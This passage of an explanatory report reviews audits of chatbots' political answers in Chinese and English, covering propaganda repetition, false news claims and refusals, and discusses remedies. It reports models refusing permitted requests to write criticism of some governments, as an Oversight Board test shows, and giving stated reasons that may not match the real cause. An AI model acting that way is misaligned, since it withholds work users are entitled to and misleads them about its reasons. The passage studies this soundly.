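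These rates are low, but most of the questions did not mention China, so they gave the models little occasion to repeat propaganda. This also makes the gap between languages harder to interpret. When asked a general question about poverty, a model may use a Chinese government programme as its example if it is answering in Chinese, and an American one if it is answering in English. Only praise for the Chinese programme could count as propaganda. Huang and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often added flattering Chinese examples. In the answers they examined for official vocabulary, o3-mini-high added only two official phrases per script to those already in the questions, so some of its flagged answers may only repeat the wording of the question.

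One person checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels. The paper describes 30 flagged and 30 unflagged answers per model, but its agreement scores fit only 15 flagged and 45 unflagged. If those were the actual numbers, the checker agreed with 13 of the 15 propaganda labels for o3-mini-high and 12 of the 15 for DeepSeek-R1, and found no missed propaganda in o3-mini-high's 45 unflagged answers. Zero misses in 45 is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, which would more than double o3-mini-high's propaganda rate in simplified Chinese. The direction of the language gap is therefore much more certain than the exact percentages.

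### The US government's scores

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models.

CAISI used a set of 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. A model's score is the average percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agree with. An answer that repeated one of five talking points would score 20%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives DeepSeek V3.1's scores as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. The US models scored 2% to 3%. If that range covers both languages, the US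 models' scores as a group differed by at most about one percentage point between English and Chinese.

The newest scores of this kind come from CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These figures can't be compared with DeepSeek's from September because CAISI had since expanded its question set. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) include no such score.

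CAISI did this work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary presented the September results as proof that "American AI dominates". The agency therefore had an interest in finding a large gap between US and Chinese models, but no obvious interest in finding one between a model's Chinese and English answers. That second gap was large for both DeepSeek and Kimi.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their published weights, without the filters that a company can add to its own website or app. The Chinese models' tilt toward Chinese state narratives must therefore come at least partly from training.

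### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, which asks about specific false stories, finds much higher rates. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports the company's July 2026 audit of ten Western chatbots and DeepSeek. The audit used ten false claims, five targeting Taiwan and five targeting the West. For each claim, one prompt asked neutrally whether it was true and another assumed that it was, which gave 20 answers per chatbot in each language.

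The chatbots repeated the false claim in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin ones. Without DeepSeek, which is included in both averages, the rates come to about 23% and 31%. NewsGuard's figures for the two groups of claims suggest that the Mandarin rate may be a point or so lower still:

| Claims about | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

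The chatbots did worst on Taiwan in both languages. NewsGuard suggests this is probably because few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media make up much of what a chatbot can find. That would also explain why switching to English helped less on Taiwan than on the West.

Mistral's Vibe repeated false claims in 38% of its answers overall, and twice as often in Mandarin as in English. That works out to about 25% in English and 50% in Mandarin, where DeepSeek had the same rate. Meta AI's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, or from two answers to five. ChatGPT had the lowest overall rate, at 13%.

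Seven Western chatbots, including Claude, did worse in Mandarin, and three (ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi) did worse in English. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The average gap therefore suggests that language matters but does not establish it, and ten claims are too few to be sure of the gap's size.

These chatbots could search the web, and some of their sources differed between languages. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, Vibe replied that there was no credible evidence of one. In Mandarin, it said they had and cited Xinhua. The Mandarin answers also cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while the English answers never cited Sputnik.

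NewsGuard also found stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. Such a count can include answers that only attribute the claim to Beijing, a problem Ko found in similar keyword lists. But some answers clearly stated the phrases as fact. For example, NewsGuard asked Pi to write a post claiming that US officials had failed to attend an expensive banquet given by Taiwan's foreign minister. Pi refused in English because the story was unverified. In Mandarin, it ignored the request and answered that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

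### The NPR test in English

NewsGuard also worked with the US broadcaster NPR on a test of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, with two questions about each. All the questions were in English, so the results don't show whether the chatbots answer differently in Chinese.

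The chatbots correctly debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It counted all other answers as failures, even if they were partly right. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

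The failure rate of about a quarter is close to NewsGuard's English rate in July, although the claims and scoring differed. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines when a chatbot's answer counted as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots can also warn users about a source. When asked how many people had signed the petition against Lai, ChatGPT said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

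State-aligned websites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This doesn't prove that the websites caused the failures, since stories with little reliable coverage would lead to both more state-aligned sources and more errors.

### The 60% failure rate of Chinese chatbots

A year earlier, NewsGuard had tested five Chinese chatbots on ten other pro-China claims. The headline of Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, gives the English result, and the rate in Mandarin was 66.67%. Both figures include answers in which the chatbot avoided the question:

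| Type of answer | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 40% | 42% |
| Did not answer the question | 20% | 24.67% |
| Debunked the claim | 40% | 33.33% |

The comparable figures are therefore 40% and 42% for the Chinese chatbots in 2025, and about 23% and 31% for the Western ones in July 2026. Even this comparison is rough, because the claims were different and the 2025 percentages appear to count three answers from each chatbot per claim instead of two. The third answer was probably to a prompt designed to produce misinformation, and NewsGuard left answers to such prompts out of its main 2026 rates.

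In 2025, NewsGuard tested the Western chatbots on only two of the ten claims. All ten chatbots debunked the claim that Lai has a Chinese identity card. Nine also debunked the claim that China had seized a disputed reef near the Philippines, while Meta AI confirmed it.

A fairer comparison followed in August 2026. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Both groups faced the same ten claims, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). NewsGuard attributes the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' frequent refusals, so their users are much less likely to get a correction but not necessarily much more likely to get a false answer.

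The Chinese chatbots of 2025 behaved almost the same way in both languages. Lin and Sadeghi conclude that they promote Beijing's narratives by design, regardless of language. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek and Kimi show that this is not true in general. The two tests may differ because NewsGuard's claims were mostly about recent events, for which a chatbot depends heavily on the sources it can find, whereas CAISI asked about Chinese history and politics.

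### Why small tests can overstate the problem

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a much larger audit of how chatbots respond to Russian propaganda. Their system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. When the question was about a Kremlin narrative, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

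They argue that earlier tests overstated the problem mainly because they used few questions and scored the answers by hand. A small sample can push a rate up or down, but choosing questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong makes it too high. NewsGuard picks false stories that are already spreading, and half of those in its July audit concerned Taiwan, where reliable coverage is scarce. Its 33% is best read as the failure rate on difficult questions. Such questions are also rare in practice, since few of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat opened with Chinese politics.

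The choice of questions matters less for the comparison between languages, because the chatbots received the same ten claims in both. A test made up of hard questions could still show a larger average gap between languages than users normally see, because a chatbot may answer easy questions correctly in either language.

Part of the gap may come from a general loss of accuracy outside English, which could account for some of the false claims in Mandarin. In Greene and Shapiro's audit of information about voting in the 2026 US elections, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English, and errors about polling places can be explained without government propaganda. NewsGuard did not test a third language, which could have shown whether accuracy also fell there. A general loss of accuracy would not explain why the Mandarin answers contained more of Beijing's stock phrases.

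### Refusals on sensitive topics in China

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations, and counted the refusals. The topics came from Human Rights Watch reports, posts that Chinese censors had removed, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Many of the questions simply asked for information, for instance about the journalist Gao Yu.

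When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five US models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu write that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but any difference must be tiny for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which had refusal rates of 0% in Chinese. Within each model, the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese models and the others.

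The count probably misses some refusals. The researchers identified them by typical phrases and a 100-character limit, so a long, polite refusal would count as an answer. They did not test Claude or Gemini.

They also measured how many responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the US models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the US models, though BaiChuan refused most of the questions and so gave fewer answers that could be wrong.

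Pan and Xu think that government rules are an important cause of the Chinese models' refusals. On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models refused much less often and the gap with the US models narrowed, which would not happen if the Chinese models were just worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023. But that is a single model, and Pan and Xu stress that their study cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals.

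Other tests can produce very different rates. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, mentions a study in which DeepSeek-R1 refused 85% of questions on politically controversial subjects. Refusal rates, like rates of false claims, are hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

### Requests to criticise a government

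US models refuse more often when asked to write criticism than when asked for information. The TechCrunch article describes a 2025 test by the developer xlr8harder, who gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and other models a set of requests critical of the Chinese government. According to Best of AI's summary of the article, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B were both less likely to comply in Chinese than in English.

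The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared governments instead of languages. It asked models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for critical flyers and poems about different countries. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

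Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write one against China's leader, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or Thailand's king, according to AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Trump.

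The Board points out that a model's stated reason for an answer is poor evidence of the real one, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what caused its answer. The Board used a small number of prompts and does not claim to know the cause. Its averages include DeepSeek, so they don't measure Western models alone.

### What the refusals suggest about the cause

Two researchers in the TechCrunch article, Chris Russell and Vagrant Gautam, point to the training text. Chinese text online contains less criticism of the Chinese government than English text does, so a model has fewer examples of such criticism to imitate in Chinese. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, but a lack of examples should mainly produce vague or inaccurate criticism. A base model will still write something when asked for a kind of essay it has rarely seen, and post-training teaches a chatbot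 to decline. GPT-4o, which presumably also learned from censored Chinese text, refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. A shortage of critical text could make refusals more likely, but it is probably not enough to cause them.

Uneven safety training can explain refusals more directly. If a model learns to decline harmful requests mostly from English examples, it may apply that training inconsistently in Chinese, refusing too little or too much. In NewsGuard's 2023 test, ChatGPT wrote false stories in Chinese that it had mostly refused to write in English. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too cautious in Chinese, perhaps because it treated strong political language as more dangerous in that language. A weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost any result. Researchers could test it by making the same requests in other languages, such as Spanish or Thai, where a general failure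 of safety training should also appear.

A third possibility is that companies deliberately filter requests about elections or named politicians, either by training the model to decline them or by adding a separate program that checks each request. A simple filter should treat Trump and Xi alike and give similar refusals in every language. The Oversight Board's results don't fit this, because the models criticised some leaders and not others. A filter with a list of protected leaders could produce such results, but nobody has shown that a Western developer uses one. The Board also tested the models through Google's and Microsoft's business services, so it could have missed filters that a company adds only to its consumer app.

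Concern for the user may explain some of the difference between countries. Handing out a flyer against the king is far more dangerous in Thailand than in Britain, so a model trained to avoid harm could refuse to write one even if it doesn't defer to Thai law. Claude Opus 4 warned in one refusal that protest materials could put people at risk. Models that advised against protesting restrictive governments often mentioned the danger and the law, and seldom praised the government.

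The same concern could affect the language comparison, since someone who asks in simplified Chinese for an essay against Xi may live where publishing it is a crime. As with tone, researchers could test for this by stating that the user lives in, for instance, Canada. If the extra refusals in Chinese disappeared, concern for the user would be the likely reason. If they remained, and the model still criticised Trump freely in Chinese, the cause would more likely be what the model had learned from Chinese text about China.

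## Ways to reduce the difference between languages

Developers can change the text a model learns from, train the finished model further on political questions in Chinese, or change how the chatbot handles a question when someone asks it. The evidence for each remedy is mostly indirect because it comes from experiments with other aims.

### Filtering the training text

The simplest filter blocks a list of official websites. It would miss most copies, because only about 12% of the pages that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media came from known government or news sites. Those sites also supply 7.64% of all the Chinese documents in the collection. If a developer blocked every one of them, the share of matching documents would barely fall from its original 1.64%:

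share after blocking = 1.64% × (1 − 0.122) / (1 − 0.0764) ≈ 1.56%

The developer would have thrown away one Chinese document in 13 for almost nothing.

A better filter would compare each document's wording with state articles, as the researchers did, and catch copies wherever they appear. It would remove few Chinese documents overall, but almost a quarter of those that mention the Central Committee's plenums. Some of these pages probably quote official text to analyse or criticise it. The developer would also need an up-to-date collection of state articles, and the scripted articles in the study end in 2022.

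Down-weighting is a milder option. The developer keeps the state text but shows it to the model less often. If state text makes up a share p of the pages on a subject, and the developer samples it at a fraction w of the normal rate, its new share is:

new share = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

For the plenums, the matched pages' share (p) is about 24%. Sampling those pages at a tenth of the normal rate (w = 0.1) would reduce it to about 3%. The model would still learn what the Party says about its own meetings, but mostly from other people's writing.

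The Llama 2 experiment roughly tests the effect of filtering out documents whose wording resembles state-coordinated media. Training the model on general Chinese web text without those documents still made its answers more favourable to China, though less so than training it on scripted news. A filter would therefore probably reduce the difference between languages without eliminating it, and it couldn't restore the criticism that censors deleted.

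Ahmed and colleagues go further and recommend removing "sanitized content" from the training data. By this they mean whatever is left after censorship, including what people wrote while censoring themselves. Taken literally, the term covers nearly everything on mainland websites, including recipes and medical advice. A chatbot trained without it would probably be much worse at Chinese. In *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, Zuckerman explains that companies resist this kind of selection because models become more capable when trained on huge numbers of documents than on a carefully chosen few. Developers have even used pirated books and transcripts of YouTube videos to get more text.

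This is also why Courtney Manning of the American Security Project expects companies to keep collecting text indiscriminately and correct their models later. But Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the effect of particular training text without making the model worse.

### Training on political questions in Chinese

In post-training, a developer could add Chinese questions about subjects such as the National People's Congress, with example answers that meet the same standard as the English ones. People who read Chinese well would have to write or check those answers.

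Refusals seem to be the easiest part to change. In the Oversight Board's test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical flyers and poems, whatever the country. Osmonbekov reports that Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping. Both models come from Google and probably learned from similar web text, so later training may well explain the difference. But the Board asked its questions in English, so the comparison doesn't show how either model behaves in Chinese.

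There is less evidence on tone. Translating the question-answering examples into Chinese narrowed the gap between the retrained Llama 2 models and the comparison model, even though the examples were not designed to correct political bias. Weeber and colleagues found that corrections made in English carried over to four other European languages. Such corrections might also carry over to Chinese, but nobody has shown this.

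A model can also learn the right answers to the questions it was trained on without changing its answers to other questions. GPT-4o-mini's answers were uneven in this way, whatever the cause. Its answers to Ko's Taiwan questions were perfect, but its answers on the South China Sea were much closer to China's position in Mandarin than in English.

Corrections can also go wrong. Waight and colleagues mention two American cases unrelated to China. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok had steered it towards one political topic, and Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. A company also has to decide what a correct answer about Xinjiang is. For this reason, Manning objects to proposals for "truth barometers" that would flag propaganda inside a chatbot. She thinks they could become another kind of censorship, according to press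 coverage collected in American Security Project's *ASP Report on CCP Propaganda in U.S. AI Responses Featured in Politico* (2025).

Companies have not yet removed the shift, which all nine models still showed in the rerun of Waight and colleagues' audit. Researchers say the companies have done little to fix the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026).

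### Translating the question into English

A chatbot could translate a Chinese question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back into Chinese. This should remove most of the measured difference between the languages.

Ahmed and colleagues tested half of this procedure by asking questions in English and having the models answer in Chinese. Across the seven models and both Chinese scripts, refusals fell from 17,685 to 8,741. The models had refused far more questions about dissidents when the team asked in Chinese.

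The team also trained word embeddings on the answers. With Chinese questions, GPT-4o and both Claude models placed the sensitive subjects significantly closer to opinionated adjectives in traditional-character answers than in simplified-character ones. With English questions, no model showed this difference. But with Chinese questions the Claude models had also shown it for random nouns, so only GPT-4o's result is good evidence about politics. The team still found some bias with other measures when the questions were in English, but the models were writing their answers in Chinese, so translating a finished English answer should work better.

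Waight and colleagues warn that forced translation or extensive fine-tuning (further training to adjust the answers) would remove only "a visible symptom" and leave the state's influence on the model in place. Their Llama 2 experiment shows why, since scripted news in Chinese also changed the model's English answers, though by less. A chatbot that always answered through English would pass this influence on to everyone, and researchers could no longer detect it by comparing languages.

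Translation also adds two steps to every answer, and each can introduce errors. The translator is usually a language model too, so it might translate "crackdown" into a softer Chinese word. Some information, such as the details of a local court case, appears only in a model's Chinese training text, and the model may fail to produce it when answering in English. If English writing is unfairly harsh about China, Chinese speakers would get that bias instead.

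### Searching for sources and naming them

A chatbot that searches the web can name its sources, and its developer can label state outlets or rank them lower. A chatbot that learned a claim from a state newspaper normally repeats it without mentioning the newspaper. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the *Nature* study, says in Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world* that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message". He thinks people would react differently, some more positively and some more negatively, if they knew an answer came from the *People's Daily*.

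Web search alone is not enough. The Western chatbots in NewsGuard's July 2026 audit could search, yet they repeated false claims in about 31% of their Mandarin answers. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study by the FDD, a US think tank, which found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of chatbot responses. That study asked about global conflicts in general, and a chatbot can cite a state outlet without agreeing with it, but chatbots clearly use such outlets often.

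Better sources might also help less than some headline figures suggest. In NewsGuard's August comparison, the Chinese chatbots relied more on Chinese state media than the Western ones did, but refusals explain most of the gap in failure rates. According to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots fail the pro-China misinformation test*, the Chinese chatbots declined to respond 24% of the time and the Western ones only 0.5%. Without these refusals, the failure rate falls from 53% to about 29% for the Chinese chatbots and from 24% to about 23.5% for the Western ones.

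A chatbot that is asked a question in Chinese could search in both Chinese and English and report where the pages it finds conflict. This would be an easy improvement, but it would not change what the model learned in training, which also affects how it summarises those pages.

### Testing before release

An English-only test, like NVIDIA's, cannot show whether a model's answers change with the language. A more useful test would ask a model the same political questions in English, in simplified and traditional Chinese, and in a control language such as Portuguese. Collecting enough answers is feasible, since Guey and colleagues collected almost 20,000 for a single study. It is harder to find people who can check the translations and the judgements in each language.

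Ahmed and colleagues call for a standard benchmark for censorship bias so that researchers can compare models. They also suggest extending the method to other languages. Arabic is one candidate, because its dialects are spoken in countries with different internet controls. Developers can train their models on the questions in any public benchmark, so some of the questions would have to stay secret.

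Their advice to users is more doubtful. They suggest choosing smaller models, which they found less affected than larger ones, and add that Anthropic's models seemed the least affected. The advice about size fits the *Nature* audit, in which the larger model from each company shifted more. But smaller models also tend to make more mistakes, so their answers may be no better overall. The finding about Anthropic's models comes from a comparison of two Chinese scripts, which is weak evidence about the shift between Chinese and English. That shift was large in Claude 3 Opus.

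### Disclosing the training data

If developers disclosed their training data, researchers could check whether the other remedies address the right cause, though disclosure alone would not change any answers. Ahmed and colleagues write that greater transparency from developers would let them make a stronger claim about the cause of the differences they found. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* also lists transparency about training data among the concerns that the *Nature* study raises. Ceron and colleagues were able to compare OLMo 3's political positions directly with those in its training documents because its training data are public. Nobody outside the companies can do this for ChatGPT or Claude.

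A company that published all its training data would reveal trade secrets to competitors and could give publishers evidence for copyright lawsuits. It could disclose much less and still help. For example, it could run the five-word matching on its Chinese training text and publish the share of documents that match state-coordinated media, before and after filtering. This would show how closely a commercial training set resembles the public collection that Waight and colleagues searched.

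### What the companies have said

The companies have said little publicly about the findings. When Osmonbekov asked about the *Nature* study and the Oversight Board's report, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Google's objections to the NPR test were about English questions and how NPR scored the answers. Microsoft's statements about censorship abroad were about Bing's search results and suggestions, not Copilot's answers in Chinese.

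Anthropic has published a test of whether Claude is politically "even-handed", and reports a score of 94%. Osmonbekov's article does not give the languages of the test. If the test was only in English, Claude could get a perfect score and still answer very differently in Chinese.

The Oversight Board wants developers to check in advance how a product could harm people's rights, a process called human rights due diligence, and to reduce the risks they find. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the Board warns that companies may otherwise extend illegitimate limits on speech around the world, intentionally or not. Ahmed and colleagues similarly want companies to include censorship bias in their existing commitments to "safety" and "responsibility", and to look for it at every stage of a model's production.

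### Free state media and paywalled news

All the remedies that depend on better text are harder to carry out because state newspapers are usually free to copy, while independent publishers increasingly charge readers or withhold their work from AI companies. A government that wants people to read its articles has no reason to put them behind a paywall. Waight and colleagues also point out that state-owned media have not faced the financial pressure that has weakened newspapers in democracies.

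A developer who wants a more balanced collection of Chinese text has to pay for it, for instance by licensing news from Taiwan or from Chinese-language publishers overseas. Removing state text costs less but leaves fewer documents about Chinese politics. If every company uses only free text, independent publishers get no money from AI and have more reason to block crawlers, which increases the state's share of the text that crawlers can still collect.

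The *Nature* team also worries that once governments know freely available text can change what chatbots tell millions of people, they will have a stronger incentive to publish more of it.

### China's plan to export training data

China now also produces text specifically for training AI. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026), a *New York Times* report republished in Spanish, describes Beijing's plan to make and export high-quality training data. According to Christian Daily International's summary of the report, China's National Data Administration wants the country to be a leading data exporter by 2028, with datasets in more than two dozen strategic fields. In July 2026 Beijing promised to share data with dozens of developing countries.

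WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), a dataset from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is already available. It covers history, law, medicine, sport and current events, and its makers designed it to fit "mainstream Chinese values". It comes in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

The plan has commercial aims too. Chinese AI companies struggle to get data from separate government departments and firms. The administration wants to remove these barriers and to hire experts to label data, as American companies do. Kenton Thibaut, who studies Beijing's technology strategy at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, thinks the exports and the spread of cheap Chinese models both help to make developing countries dependent on Chinese technology.

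None of this is evidence that WanJuan has changed a Western model. GPT-3.5 already showed the language shift in 2023, years before the export plan, and the state text that Waight and colleagues traced was news for Chinese readers. Osmonbekov notes that neither the *Nature* study nor the Oversight Board's report shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

WanJuan could still matter in future, especially in languages other than Chinese. Scripted news in Chinese had less effect on Llama 2's answers in Russian and Vietnamese, which share few tokens with Chinese, but text already written in those languages would not depend on shared tokens. Waight and colleagues also expect influence to be strongest in languages that are rare in the training data, where a small collection makes up a larger share of that data. But a developer can exclude a named dataset much more easily than millions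 of copied phrases on ordinary websites.

### Should the answers be identical?

ABC News reports that the *Nature* team asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how you define "democracy". People disagree about whether a developer should correct such a difference, and in which direction.

The case for identical answers is that the truth does not depend on the user's language. Ahmed and colleagues are most concerned about Chinese speakers abroad, many of whom emigrated as political refugees. These people mostly read Chinese-language news from outside the mainland, but ChatGPT's answers to their questions in Chinese may be shaped by mainland censorship. The researchers say they know of no study on how this group uses chatbots. They recommend "multilingual alignment", by which they mainly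 mean that a model's abilities should not vary widely between languages.

However, giving the same answer in every language requires choosing one version as the standard, and US companies would probably choose the English one. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT on Chinese questions in 2023 and concluded that it gave "biased commentary about China". They blamed training data that is mostly in English and, in Beijing's view, favours Western positions on human rights and Taiwan. This complaint serves the Chinese government's interests, but English text can still be biased.

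Answers that match across languages can also both be bad, as when DeepSeek V4 Pro praised the Chinese system in both languages. A company that aimed only for a favourability rate of 50% could reach it by making its English answers friendlier to Beijing.

A more modest goal is for answers to share the same facts and report disagreement. GPT-3.5's contradictory answers about whether rural children can attend urban schools clearly failed this standard, because at least one of them was wrong. The two answers about democracy are easier to reconcile. In either language, ChatGPT could explain that the Communist Party allows no opposition party to compete for national power, that the government calls its system a democracy, and that most foreign scholars reject this description. It could still use different examples for different readers.

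Reporting local disagreement is difficult where the state controls the press. A chatbot that writes "many people in China believe" may only be repeating what newspapers had to print, so it is safer to attribute an official position to the government. An answer can also describe the disagreement and leave out the facts. Copilot's Chinese answer on the Uyghurs correctly said that the international community holds different views, but a reader also needs to know about the detention camps and the evidence for them.
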